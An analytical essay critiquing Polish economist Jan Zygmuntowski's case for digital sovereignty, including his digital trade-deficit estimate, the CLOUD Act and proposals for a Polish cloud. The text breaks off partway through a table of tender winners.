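# Jan Zygmuntowski on Technological Sovereignty for Poland and Europe in AI

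## Who Zygmuntowski is and what he means by digital sovereignty

Jan Zygmuntowski, who has published as Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski since about 2025, is a Polish economist who studies digital markets. He argues that Poland, like the rest of Europe, depends too heavily on American technology companies. Polish firms and public offices rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, advertise through Google and Meta, and buy AI tools from a similarly small group of suppliers. Zygmuntowski wants the state to build some alternatives, direct its own purchases towards others, and fund this with a tax on large platforms. He calls the goal digital sovereignty. In June 2026 he told the Polish Press Agency that Europe was beginning to break its dependence while Poland moved too slowly, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland lags Europe in push for digital sovereignty, economist says* (2026).

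### Career and writings

Zygmuntowski graduated from the Warsaw School of Economics and coordinated innovation programmes at the Polish Development Fund, a state investment body. He co-founded Instrat, a progressive think tank on energy and digital policy, and chaired its board from 2015 to 2020. *Jan Zygmuntowski*, a profile on the cooperative movement website platform.coop, also lists him as co-president of the Polish Network of Economics and programme director of CoopTech Hub, a centre for digital cooperatives. He has lectured at Kozminski University in Warsaw on the political economy of new technologies, data governance and digital sovereignty, according to Internet Policy Review's *Jan J. Zygmuntowski*.

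Zygmuntowski has published with several organizations. In *Commoning in the Digital Era* (2018), an article for the journal Praktyka Teoretyczna, he examined how platforms capture value and proposed cooperatives as a counterweight. Instrat published his 2019 study of platform cooperatives, written with A. Burnicka, and his 2020 paper on a digital tax, written with two co-authors. Also in 2020, the Centrum Cyfrowe Foundation published his proposal for shared data management, and the Rozruch association published his book "Kapitalizm sieci" ("Network Capitalism").

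*Cyfrowy bilans Polski* ("Poland's digital balance", Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski 2025) is the main source for his current views. The Łukasiewicz Centre, which heads a state network of research institutes, published it without Instrat's involvement. In his foreword, the network's chief economist, Marcin Wroński, describes the recommendations as a starting point for discussion, not a complete plan of action.

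### From data as a commons to the trade balance

In the 2025 text, Zygmuntowski uses "digital sovereignty" to mean a state's ability to influence technology firms according to its own social and development needs. He credits the idea to his 2020 book. To support the goal, he also quotes the Polish government's digital strategy for 2035, which uses the term "technological sovereignty" instead.

In *Ideologia, ekonomia, infrastruktura*, a review of Zygmuntowski's book, Owczarek (2020) places its argument in the tradition of "cognitive capitalism", a current of Marxist thought about economies that run on knowledge. On this account, platforms hold a double monopoly because they dominate the advertising market and decide what users can see and do online. Zygmuntowski treated information as a "fictitious commodity", Karl Polanyi's term for something that is bought and sold but wasn't made to be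 sold. He compared the platforms' hold over the internet to the enclosure of common land. He proposed public oversight of jointly managed data and a return to economic planning, with citizens taking part.

By 2025 he was writing about imports, value chains and public procurement. He says he has chosen the economic perspective and left aside other subjects, such as the effects of digital technology on health and social relations. He still regards platforms as public infrastructure, like roads or waterworks, and still compares data extraction to colonial plunder. But he now treats the Polish state as the main actor and the digital trade deficit, which he puts at 45 billion zloty for 2024, as the main symptom.

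Under this definition, a country that effectively regulated, fined or taxed foreign companies would have some digital sovereignty even if it owned no data centres. To make the case for domestic suppliers, Zygmuntowski therefore has to show that this kind of outside influence is not enough. His argument for this rests mainly on his list of seven costs.

### Seven costs of dependence

Zygmuntowski says the costs are measurable and the evidence for them is unambiguous. The mechanisms are mostly plausible, but the evidence is much more mixed than he suggests, and little of it measures a loss in Poland.

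**Loss of control over critical processes.** When a state's digital infrastructure depends on outside suppliers, a business decision in Silicon Valley or Beijing can paralyse whole sectors of the economy. His main example is the 2008 crisis, when international banks centralised risk management and reduced their Polish branches to distributors. This cut lending to Polish companies and moved liquidity to the parent banks' home markets. He expects the same to happen with technology firms, so that once a foreign buyer owns a Polish start-up, someone abroad decides whether it uses a Polish, American, French or Chinese AI model. He argues by analogy and offers no comparable Polish case from the digital economy.

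**Capital outflow.** A shopkeeper who once advertised in the regional press now pays Google and Meta, while taxi drivers and restaurants pay up to a third of their revenue from online orders to apps based outside Poland. Zygmuntowski calls such fees "platform rent", meaning income a company gets from controlling access to a network, out of proportion to the value it adds. Money that leaves Poland creates no further jobs or tax revenue there. He estimates that each zloty spent locally on digital projects has an economic effect of about 1.5 zloty, which Poland loses when the money goes abroad. That figure comes from an International Monetary Fund paper on the United Arab Emirates, and there is no evidence that it applies to Poland. Not every payment abroad is a loss, since the shopkeeper gets customers for the money.

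**Vendor lock-in.** An institution that rents software or cloud services pays little at first. After a few years, its staff know only one system, its documents are in a proprietary format, and its other programs connect only to that supplier. Zygmuntowski argues that leaving then becomes practically impossible. His best-known example is Microsoft, which offered Office 365 and Teams to Polish schools and universities at token prices, and free during the pandemic, and so raised a generation that knows only those tools. He adds that Amazon designs its cloud services so that a customer who leaves must rewrite its entire architecture. He gives no source for his claim that the cost of moving grows exponentially, and he supplies counterexamples himself. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein and the EU's data protection supervisor have both replaced Microsoft's SharePoint with Nextcloud, an open-source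 rival. Leaving therefore seems expensive but possible.

**The value of data leaks abroad.** Companies collect data in one country and use it to develop products in another, where the well-paid research also takes place. In the British example, the National Health Service gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients without their consent, and later signed a contract with the American firm Palantir. Because a public body handed over the DeepMind data, a domestic technology industry would not by itself have prevented the transfer.

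The argument about "paying twice" concerns this cost. Users first give platforms their data for free, and companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft train AI models on it. The same users then pay a subscription for tools that rely on their unpaid contribution. Zygmuntowski calls this theft of intellectual property on a scale comparable to colonial plunder.

The first payment is open to dispute, because users received search, email and social networks in return. The comparison with plunder also fits poorly with a point he stressed in his own book, that one person's use of information does not stop another's. Colonized people lost the silver that was taken from them, but a text that has trained an American model can still train a Polish one. His remaining claim, that people who supplied a valuable input received no part of the proceeds, is serious, but it has little to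 do with nationality except in where the profits end up. A user in Ohio also pays twice, as would a Polish user whose posts were used without payment to train a Polish model. The argument supports paying contributors, or managing data jointly as he proposed in 2020, better than it supports buying Polish.

Large companies can suppress local innovation by buying promising rivals or outspending them, so access to capital, rather than the quality of the service, can decide who wins a new market. Zygmuntowski says Facebook acquired the apps Moves, tbh and Hello only to close them in 2018. He is wrong about Hello, which was Facebook's own product, and Facebook ran Moves for four years before closing it. Uber is a stronger example. It accumulated 31.5 billion dollars in operating losses between 2009 and 2023, which he says subsidised fares that local competitors could not match.

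**Brain drain.** Poland educates excellent specialists who then build other countries' companies. Zygmuntowski names Klarna, OpenAI, DeepMind, OVH and ICEYE, and he blames a lack of ambitious work at home as much as lower pay. He compares the loss with the more than 20 billion zloty that Poland spends on higher education each year, though that sum covers all students in all subjects. OpenAI is a good example, since its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki both studied at the University of Warsaw. Klarna's founder is of Polish descent but grew up in Sweden, so it is a poor example. Klarna, OVH and ICEYE are Swedish, French and Finnish firms, so some of the losses he counts are to Poland's EU partners.

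**Risk to national security.** Zygmuntowski considers this the most dramatic harm. A state that needs a civilian platform to function relies on someone else for part of its security. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia in response to a planned media law, and he says the block caused losses of 600 million Australian dollars. The episode is relevant to the gap in his definition because a government tried to influence a foreign firm through legislation and the firm retaliated. It also shows the limits of the threat, since Facebook restored the news within about a week, after the government had amended the bill, and Australia passed its law.

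### Starlink and the Criminal Court's email

Zygmuntowski gets important details wrong in his two most striking security examples, which have become standard in the European debate. *Suwerenne AI po polsku* (Konopczyński, 2026) also lists his examples of "digital" sanctions on members of the International Criminal Court and threats to cut off Ukraine's Starlink among the shocks that turned European governments towards sovereignty.

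Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski writes that Musk switched it off over part of Ukraine in September 2022, which made a planned operation against the Russian fleet impossible. He cites a 2025 Reuters investigation, but it concerns a shutdown during the land offensive around Kherson, and SpaceX has disputed its account. The planned attack on the fleet was a separate episode. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had turned off coverage near Crimea to stop an attack by sea drones, then corrected himself, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it.

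Zygmuntowski has apparently merged the two. His broader point still holds, because in either version a private owner abroad decided where an army at war could communicate. But Ukraine had no comparable service available. Relying on this one left its army exposed, but also gave it a capability that no domestic supplier could have provided.

Zygmuntowski writes that Microsoft arbitrarily blocked the mailboxes of International Criminal Court staff who were investigating Israeli war crimes. He gives no source, and the known facts are narrower. The United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and he later lost access to his Microsoft email. In June 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped its services to the court. Microsoft did acknowledge that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, but it did not explain publicly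 who had done it.

Zygmuntowski describes several employees and a company's whim, but the case involves one official and a sanctions order. The corrected version arguably supports his argument better, because a customer can negotiate with a capricious supplier or switch to another American one, while an order from Washington binds every company under US jurisdiction, however friendly its managers are. Dependence on companies under US jurisdiction also explains his concern about the CLOUD Act, the US law on access to data that such companies control.

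### Sovereignty or autonomy

Few people in Warsaw or Brussels now dispute that the dependence exists. Zygmuntowski cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which estimates that the EU depends on foreign countries for 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The figure conveys the scale but doesn't separate things a buyer could replace in a month from things that would take a decade. It also treats the EU as a single unit, so a Polish office running French software does not count as dependent. Zygmuntowski may well count that office as dependent, because his unit is Poland.

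Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, describe the concept as highly contested, though popular in democratic and authoritarian countries alike. Poland's digital affairs minister, Gawkowski (2026), also uses the term in *Suwerenność cyfrowa jako fundament bezpieczeństwa państwa*, where he extends sovereignty beyond borders and military strength to include control of a country's own digital space.

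The Polish Economic Institute, a public research body, prefers "technological autonomy" to "sovereignty". Its June 2026 policy paper, *Autonomia zamiast suwerenności* (Leśniewicz, 2026), defines technological autonomy as a political community's capacity to make and carry out its own decisions about technology in line with its own goals. Leśniewicz argues that "sovereignty" stresses formal independence from outside authority, when what matters in practice is knowing which technologies are critical and keeping adequate control over them. He adds that the word implies a final decision-maker, which suits a state but not a union of states, and that it encourages people to see technology purely as geopolitical rivalry and to forget welfare and democracy.

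These objections apply more to the word "sovereignty" than to Zygmuntowski's position. He asks for influence over firms, not supreme authority. He rejects self-sufficiency as an ambitious but unrealistic goal, just as Leśniewicz says that autonomy does not mean autarky. His short-term target is for local alternatives to win back 20 to 30% of the markets for digital advertising, cloud services and online commerce, which would leave most of each market with its current providers.

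Leśniewicz and Zygmuntowski differ on how far a free choice among several foreign suppliers makes a country sovereign. Leśniewicz considers that choice a large part of autonomy, and where Poland cannot soon build a technology itself, he recommends diversifying suppliers and securing the terms of access. Zygmuntowski wants domestic capacity as well. He warns against attempts to "sabotage" the Polish strategy, such as a category of "trusted partners" that would rank equal to domestic suppliers, which he says contradicts the logic of sovereignty.

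He does not say who these partners are. If he means American firms that sell through a Polish intermediary, the warning follows from everything else he writes. Taken literally, the warning also covers companies from other EU countries, and he is inconsistent about those. He lists a French AI model beside American and Chinese ones as a choice that a foreign owner might impose on a Polish firm. Yet he praises Nextcloud, which is German, as a European alternative to the American giants, and he wants Poland to certify products along the lines of the European Commission's sovereignty scale for cloud services.

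Two things could reconcile these positions. Nextcloud is open source, so a Polish office can run and alter it on its own machines, and who controls the software then matters more than where it comes from. Zygmuntowski also objects only to ranking suppliers *equally*, which leaves room to prefer Polish suppliers first, other Europeans next and everyone else last. He never spells out such an order, though a procurement official would need one.

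Other Polish analysts see a danger in this kind of national preference. Jęcz (2025), in *Techsuwerenność Europy*, argues that technological sovereignty is neither autarky nor national protectionism. He says that no European country can match the United States or China alone, and that member states which shield their own firms could make the whole project fail. His report had a commercial partner, Orange Polska, which has a French parent company and would gain from equal treatment. Retaliation by other countries would also hurt Poland, whose IT firms, as Zygmuntowski himself notes, sell their services mainly to Germany, the United States, Austria and Britain.

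Zygmuntowski's suspicion of European partners still has support within the Polish Economic Institute. Święcicki, who heads its digital economy team and prefers a view of sovereignty close to strategic autonomy, warns in *Między suwerennością a współzależnością* (2026) that if EU firms merely take over the dominant position of non-EU firms, dependence will only shift to other countries. Leśniewicz likewise fears an autonomy that serves only the largest member states. Both would respond by shaping EU rules so that Polish companies can win contracts and join consortia, whereas Zygmuntowski would start with preferences at home.

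The EU has not settled the matter either. Its trade doctrine since the pandemic, "open strategic autonomy", combines open markets with intervention to make the European economy more resilient. Jęcz treats technological sovereignty as one of the doctrine's tools. Member states disagree about how far to intervene. Święcicki reports that in the debate over the Industrial Accelerator Act, a proposed law to strengthen European industry, France wanted public contracts to favour EU companies, Germany defended international cooperation, and the Nordic countries warned against too much regulation. Zygmuntowski's reasoning is similar to the French government's, but he applies it to Poland instead of Europe.

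## How he measures Poland's and Europe's dependence

Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski argues that ordinary trade statistics make Poland look strong in digital technology but obscure a weakness, because contract programming counts as a success. He cites a surplus of 179.1 billion zloty in services in 2023, with information and communications technology (ICT) making up 14.3% of service exports.

Zygmuntowski measures dependence by counting payments for digital products, because he thinks they show who controls the flow of value. When consumers in Poland subscribe to a foreign app, he counts their payments as imports. He doesn't count the fee a Polish subcontractor earns for writing features for that app, which is an export of ICT services. His measure covers games, e-books, cloud services, targeted advertising, and the fees that booking, delivery and shopping platforms charge, but not the price of the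 hotel room or meal itself.

### The "digital assembly plant"

This distinction supports his thesis that Poland has become a "digital assembly plant" (*cyfrowa montownia*). A subcontractor gets paid once for its code, while the owner of the product earns from it for years. Much of the Polish industry consists of service centres that do low-value work for global corporations, and rising wages are eroding the cost advantage that attracted them. Zygmuntowski thinks a low place in the value chain hurts more in software than in manufacturing, since a factory at least ties jobs and tax revenue to a location.

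His main evidence is labour productivity, which he calculated from Eurostat data. In 2023, Polish ICT had the lowest in the EU, at half the EU average. This is consistent with his thesis but doesn't prove it. Luxembourg, Malta, Belgium and Cyprus lead his ranking, while Sweden, which he calls Europe's Silicon Valley, is only tenth. Productivity measured this way evidently depends on more than owning successful brands, and probably also on where multinationals book their profits. Wages and prices are also lower in Poland in every industry, and he doesn't say whether he adjusted for this. A better test would be whether Polish ICT lags the EU average by more than the rest of the Polish economy does.

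His definition also excludes ICT services, which are one of Poland's strengths. Even on the most cautious reading of the figures he cites, Poland exports more than 25 billion zloty of these services a year, about nine times his figure for digital products. The Handbook on Measuring Digital Trade, which the WTO publishes with other international bodies, defines digital trade by the nature of the transaction, so it includes remote programming for a foreign client. According to the handbook, existing statistical frameworks are still suitable for measuring trade, though they don't show digital trade separately. A Polish company's payment to Google in Ireland is therefore already in the services account, but isn't identified as digital. It would be a mistake to subtract Zygmuntowski's deficit from the 179.1 billion surplus, because such payments would be counted twice.

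### How the estimate works

Zygmuntowski took his data from a public database by César Hidalgo's team at the Center for Collective Learning, a research group in Toulouse and Budapest. Stojkoski, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Digital Product Trade through Corporate Revenue Data*, explain how they built it:

1. They identified 187 corporations that earned more than a billion dollars in 2020 and did most of their business online. With subsidiaries, this made 2,502 firms. They collected the firms' revenues for 2016 to 2021 and divided them among 29 types of product.
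2. From AppMagic, a market intelligence company, they obtained data on what people in 60 countries, including Poland, spent on mobile apps and games. Zygmuntowski describes these data as numbers of downloads, but they are amounts in dollars.
3. They trained a machine-learning model on the app and game data and used it to estimate what each country spent on each corporation's other products, such as Google's advertising. The model follows the logic of a "gravity model", in which trade grows with the size of two economies and shrinks with the distance between them. It also takes account of shared language and internet access.
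4. They rescaled the estimates so that each corporation's sales added up to its reported revenue and, where it published regional figures, matched those as well.
5. They assigned the sales to exporting countries in two ways, by the location of subsidiaries and by the location of headquarters. Zygmuntowski uses the headquarters version throughout.

His bibliography lists *Estimating digital product trade through corporate revenue data* under a different title, with five co-authors who did not write it and the article number 1234. The paper appeared in 2024 as article 5262 in volume 15 of Nature Communications. His link leads to the right dataset, so these errors don't affect the numbers.

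The third step is the weakest. In tests on products it had not seen, the model had a mean squared error of 23.14, about 5% lower than the 24.44 of a simple linear regression. Because the model predicts the logarithm of spending, a single estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, although the many cases of zero spending inflate the error. The rescaling removes part of the problem, and some errors cancel out in the totals. Poland's share of each corporation's European sales remains uncertain because the model infers it from consumer apps and games, while cloud services and most advertising are sold to businesses. Stojkoski and colleagues warn about this, as does Zygmuntowski.

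Official bodies have no ready alternative. The OECD's *Deriving experimental estimates of digital trade* (2025) also uses imputation and modelling to fill gaps.

The headquarters rule is Zygmuntowski's own choice. It treats everything Google sells to Polish customers as an American export, even when a Polish subsidiary makes the sale. He uses it to avoid the distortion from tax havens, since much of this trade would otherwise seem to come from Ireland. That is a good reason, but the rule counts the full price as an import, including the part that pays for staff, offices and taxes in Poland, so it overstates how much money leaves the country. The rule also makes his warning that digital imports will weigh on the overall trade balance, and therefore on the zloty, harder to accept, because official statistics don't treat a subsidiary's local sales as trade.

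A country's position under this rule can depend on where a few companies have their headquarters. Only six countries count as net exporters: the United States, China, Uruguay, Sweden, Singapore and Cyprus. Uruguay is on the list largely because Mercado Libre, a South American e-commerce company, moved its headquarters to Montevideo. Zygmuntowski gives no figures for Poland under the subsidiary rule, so readers can't tell how much his choice of rule affects the Polish result.

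### The results for Poland and the EU

Zygmuntowski puts Poland's 2024 digital imports at 47.9 billion zloty and its exports at 2.8 billion, a deficit of about 45 billion. Advertising, cloud services and e-commerce make up 84% of the imports. Most of this comes from the United States, with Chinese e-commerce at about 15% and growing. Between 92% and 96% of the imports come from outside the EU.

His shares add up to more than 100%, because he gives the "big three" 84% and also gives games, business software, payments, office software and video streaming about 4 to 6% each. The "big three" clearly dominate, but the 84% can't be exact if the smaller shares are right.

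The export figure is almost certainly too low. He says games are the strongest category, at 34%, which would be just under a billion zloty. Yet the Polish games industry employs 14,568 specialists and sends 97% of its games to global markets, according to a report that the development ministry cites. Exports of that size would be about 65,000 zloty per specialist, well below an average Polish salary. The figure is probably low because the database covers corporations with over a billion dollars in revenue and developers of mobile apps, while Polish studios are smaller and sell many of their games for computers and consoles. Correcting this would shrink the deficit, but even tripling the exports would leave it at nearly 40 billion zloty.

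For the EU as a whole, he estimates imports of more than 520 billion dollars in 2024, or about 3% of GDP. Over 85% came from the United States and about 11% from China. No other country supplied more than 1%. The total excludes trade between member states, so Swedish music streaming in Poland counts as a Polish import but not as an EU one.

### Projecting from 2021

| Year | Polish digital imports (billion zloty) | Basis |
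|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | Company and app data, with modelling |
| 2021 | 25 | Company and app data, with modelling |
| 2024 | 47.9 | Projection |
| 2028 | 80–120 | Projection |

The data end in 2021. For later years, Zygmuntowski calculated how fast digital imports had grown as a share of GDP between 2016 and 2021, assumed that rate would continue, and multiplied the resulting share by actual or forecast GDP. Nearly half of the 47.9 billion is therefore projected growth. He explains the procedure in an annex, but the summary presents the 2024 deficit as fact.

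He also says that imports grow by 16% a year, which doesn't fit his totals. A rise from 9 to 47.9 billion in eight years is about 23% a year, and at 16% imports would have reached only about 30 billion in 2024. The 16% makes sense only as growth in the imports' share of GDP, which is the rate the annex describes. Poland's GDP grew by roughly 9% a year in current prices, so that share would have grown by about 13% a year. This is reasonably close to 16%, and averaging across categories may explain the remaining difference.

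The projection may be too high. The years 2016 to 2021 include the pandemic, and Stojkoski and colleagues estimate that world trade in digital products grew by 28% in 2020. They selected corporations that were already large in 2020, which favours those that had grown quickly, and they acknowledge that this may overstate growth. High Polish inflation in 2022 and 2023 also raised GDP in current prices, and therefore the projected imports, whether or not Amazon and Google charged more.

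Missing data could make the growth rate too high or too low. Zygmuntowski writes that his first regional calculations gave "questionable or absurd" results, because some regions had twice as many observations at the end of the period as at the start. He recalculated those rates country by country. For Polish exports, he kept only trade links with complete data, even though this meant dropping markets as large as the United States. He describes no similar correction for Polish imports, which account for nearly all of the deficit.

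Other gaps make the estimate too low. The database leaves out smaller suppliers and has no category for AI chatbots, and its data end before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Zygmuntowski adds generative AI to one chart, but he uses a growth rate for the whole sector that doesn't separate domestic from foreign sales. His balance therefore can't show how much Poland pays for foreign AI, even though he argues that public money for digitising businesses must not be spent on imported AI services. An annual deficit in the tens of billions of zloty is still credible, since imports had already reached about 25 billion in 2021 and Poland has few large exporters, but the precise figure of 45 billion is much less certain.

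### The comparison with fossil fuels

Zygmuntowski compares digital imports with energy imports. He expected digital imports to exceed those of any single energy source, including crude oil, by the end of 2025, and those of all fossil fuels combined in 2030. Poland worked for years to escape its dependence on Russian energy, building the Baltic Pipe gas pipeline as part of that effort, and he wants the same cross-party commitment for digital technology.

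The fuel and digital figures are both forecasts. The fuel figures are based on government plans for decarbonisation, so the crossover is partly due to Poland burning less coal, oil and gas. The digital figures are based on the assumption that policy doesn't change. The annex explains the projection only up to 2028 and doesn't explain how he extended it to 2030. If digital imports kept growing by 23% a year, they would reach about 168 billion zloty in 2030, and at 16% about 117 billion.

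Energy also shows that an import bill can be a poor measure of dependence. In 2022 Russia cut off Poland's gas, and Poland replaced it from other sources. Prices soared that year, so Poland's bill rose even though it depended less on Russia. Zygmuntowski notes that digital imports overtook fuels as commodity prices fell back, but those lower prices did not make any country more secure.

### The government's figures

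In June 2026 the development ministry said, in answer to a parliamentary question, that it had no estimate of its own for the digital deficit because public statistics have no single category for digital products (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, 2026). It did report a deficit of about 28.4 billion zloty in ICT goods for 2024, which it derived from official trade data. It also called for further work on the definition and method, which it said should draw on data from the statistics office, the central bank, the tax administration and public procurement, and allow international comparison.

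The 28.4 billion covers physical equipment such as computers and phones, which Zygmuntowski leaves out. The two categories hardly overlap, although the ministry calls his "broader". The difference matters for his policy because a Polish data centre that replaced Amazon's would reduce the digital deficit but probably increase the equipment deficit, as Poland would have to import the servers.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk was less cautious than the ministry. On 2 June 2026, two weeks before its answer, he told a financial congress in Sopot that Poland's deficit in digital products had grown from 9 billion zloty in 2016 to 45 billion in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish PM pledges technological sovereignty, AI investment* (2026). The Warsaw Business Journal gives the same figures, and neither account cites a source for them.

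The numbers probably come from Zygmuntowski, since they closely match his apart from two errors. His 9 billion is imports, not the deficit, and his 45 billion is for 2024, not 2025. The foreword to his text puts the two figures side by side, so they are easy to confuse. The first error hardly matters, because Polish exports were tiny in 2016. The second understates his case, since his growth rate would put the 2025 deficit at about 55 billion. More importantly, a partly projected number has become an official talking point while the responsible ministry says it can't produce a figure.

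Suteniec (2026), in *Dlaczego roczny deficyt cyfrowy Polski przekracza 60 mld zł*, already puts the annual digital deficit higher, at over 60 billion zloty, and reports that imports account for over 60% of the value of the Polish IT market. The deficit figure fits Zygmuntowski's projection, but it doesn't confirm it unless both cover the same products.

### Whether a trade deficit measures control

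Even an exact trade balance would show only who earns money from digital products, which is loosely related to who controls them. Zygmuntowski's own examples show this. Microsoft's cheap or free software for Polish schools, his best-known case of lock-in, hardly appears in the trade balance. Advertising is usually the most expensive digital import, but losing advertising for a week would do far less harm than an outage in a cheap cloud service that a hospital depends on.

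The balance can also improve because a country falls behind in digitisation. A Polish firm that keeps its accounts on paper, for example, improves it by not importing accounting software. Zygmuntowski puts digital imports at about 3% of GDP in the EU but only about 1.3% in Poland. He groups Poland with Greece and Italy as countries that import less than their income would suggest because their economies are less digitised. He presents Germany and Estonia as examples of the harm from digitising quickly through imports. He recognises part of the problem, saying that other evidence is needed to show whether low imports reflect domestic supply or low spending.

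If sovereignty means influence over technology firms, as he defines it, large imports can increase it, because sellers have more to lose in a market worth 520 billion dollars than in a small one. The EU can use that leverage only if its members act together, and the deficit doesn't show whether they do.

Święcicki and Witczak (2025), researchers at the Polish Economic Institute, looked for more direct measures and proposed indicators that follow the "technology stack", the layers of technology on which a digital service depends. In its press release for that paper, *Cele Cyfrowej dekady powinny się skupić na wzmacnianiu technologicznej suwerenności UE* (2025), the institute recommends focusing on dependence in critical areas and singles out public services, especially health.

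The European Commission takes a similar approach to cloud services in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four levels of sovereignty, according to the Polish Economic Institute's *Tygodnik Gospodarczy PIE* (2026). Such a rating can help a hospital choose a supplier, which a national trade balance can't do. The balance is better suited to estimating the outflow of money, one of the seven costs on Zygmuntowski's list.

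The Polish Network of Economics, which he co-chairs, has since also warned in its 2026 report "Cyfrowa racja stanu" ("Digital reason of state") that public administration increasingly relies on outside software suppliers, according to Money.pl's *Polska traci miliardy na obce technologie. Eksperci alarmują* (2026).

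## His proposals for cloud, computing power and AI models

### The Google Cloud agreements and the CLOUD Act

The state-controlled Polish companies Orlen (energy), Polska Grupa Lotnicza (aviation) and PZU (insurance) have made multi-year agreements with Google Cloud on cloud computing and AI. Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski calls these agreements proof that the highest levels of the Polish state don't prioritize digital sovereignty. In June 2026 he told the Polish Press Agency that US services can lawfully demand "any information and any data" from a company subject to the CLOUD Act, on grounds of national security. He argued in the same interview, reported by Polskie Radio, that storing the data in Europe does not solve this if the parent company remains under US law.

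He is right that the data's location doesn't matter. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, during a court dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. But he is wrong about "any data", because investigators still need an order under existing criminal law. For the content of emails and files, this is normally a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For some other records, such as subscriber details, a court order or subpoena is enough, and the standard is lower.

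The statute doesn't define "control". American courts usually ask whether a company has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain the data, so a US parent will often control what its Polish subsidiary stores. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said it had never happened. The statute applies to companies under US jurisdiction, whatever their nationality, so a European provider with a large American business may be exposed too.

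Providers can contest an order, but the CLOUD Act's special procedure for doing so covers only conflicts with the law of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have one, while the EU was still negotiating in 2025. Where there is no agreement, a provider can ask the judge to weigh the conflict with foreign law, such as the EU's data protection rules, but may not succeed.

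Zygmuntowski's reference to national security better fits section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies have collected the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a warrant for each target. Even that power is limited to foreign intelligence and doesn't cover everything a provider holds.

Encryption reduces the risk most for stored data, such as backups and archives. If Orlen encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the keys, Google can hand over only unreadable text. Encryption helps much less with AI, because a language model normally has to process readable text. Some chips protect data while they process it, but the customer must then trust the chip and the provider's set-up.

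### The plan for a Polish cloud

Zygmuntowski wants the government to review every cloud contract held by state companies and set binding rules for new ones. Existing contracts would have to guarantee that data stays in the country and that the customer can move it free of charge to the KCPD, the planned network of state data centres, once it opens. He would also extend the register of government IT systems to every digital product that public bodies use, and have cloud spending monitored continuously. He wants to revise the business model of Operator Chmury Krajowej, a Polish cloud company that resells foreign services.

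By his own argument, requiring data to be kept in Poland does little about the CLOUD Act as long as Google runs the service, though it could make a later move easier. Free migration would help more, but data transfer fees are the smaller part of the cost of switching, and the EU's Data Act is already due to abolish switching charges in January 2027. The larger part is rewriting programs that depend on one supplier's tools, which is the lock-in he describes, and he doesn't say who would pay for that.

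The government also cannot rewrite the contracts on its own, because Google would have to agree, and Orlen and PZU have private shareholders whose interests their boards must respect. The state has more freedom with new contracts and with Polska Grupa Lotnicza, which it owns outright.

The KCPD is meant to supply cloud services to public administration and to companies with a public mission. By late 2025 three sites had building permits, and services are due to start in 2029. Zygmuntowski wants the KCPD and the planned AI gigafactories to accept private customers too, so that firms have an alternative to the American providers. This could spread the fixed costs over more users. But a subsidised state competitor might take customers from the private Polish cloud companies he wants to support, such as CloudFerro, which serves the European Space Agency, before it took any from Amazon.

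Poland is less advanced on gigafactories. In June 2025 it expressed interest in a joint "Baltic AI Gigafactory" with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, but expressing interest doesn't bring funding. The EU has since opened the formal call and raised the number of sites it will support to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Poland also has two smaller "AI factories" under development in Poznań and Kraków.

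### Energy or capital

Zygmuntowski argues that high energy prices, rather than capital or access to technology, are the biggest obstacle to a sovereign cloud because they could make a Polish service uncompetitive. He wants planners to combine new data centres with clean power generation from the design stage. He suggests energy cooperatives that would run local "energy islands" on solar panels and biogas.

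Energy matters, but probably less than he suggests, at least for AI. A specialised AI chip that costs 30,000 dollars and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, would use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost 1,200 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 2,400 at 20 cents. Spread over five years, the chip itself would cost 6,000 dollars a year. Doubling the electricity price from 10 to 20 cents would therefore raise the total by less than a fifth, and by less still once the building, network and staff are included. A foreign provider with a data centre in Poland would face similar electricity prices.

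Capital looks like the harder constraint. The EU hopes that the seven gigafactories will attract over 10 billion euros of public money and another 20 billion of private money, or about 4.3 billion per site. One site would therefore cost roughly three years of revenue from a digital tax, at Zygmuntowski's highest estimate. Technology is also an obstacle, because the large American providers offer hundreds of ready-made services on top of raw computing power, and cheap electricity would not reproduce them.

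### SEAL and the Commission's tender

Zygmuntowski proposes that Poland rate the digital products it buys on a scale modelled on SEAL, the European Commission's scale for cloud sovereignty. He suggests that the institutes of the Łukasiewicz network, whose own centre published his proposal, act as certifiers.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assesses providers against eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, technology and security. The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective, on a scale from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4. At SEAL-2, the provider complies with EU law without the customer having to add technical protection for its data. At SEAL-3, companies outside the EU can't disrupt the service. At SEAL-4, the provider must source everything within the EU, including its chips and software.

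Zygmuntowski describes SEAL as a points system, but the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) distinguishes the SEAL thresholds from the points, which belong to an overall sovereignty score that uses 48 criteria. A good score elsewhere can't make up for missing a threshold.

He also wrote, before the result, that American and Chinese providers were in effect excluded from the Commission's 180 million euro tender because they couldn't guarantee that their home jurisdiction would not override European law. In April 2026 the Commission chose four suppliers, all of which had to reach at least SEAL-2:

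| Winner | Partners | Level |
|---|---|---|
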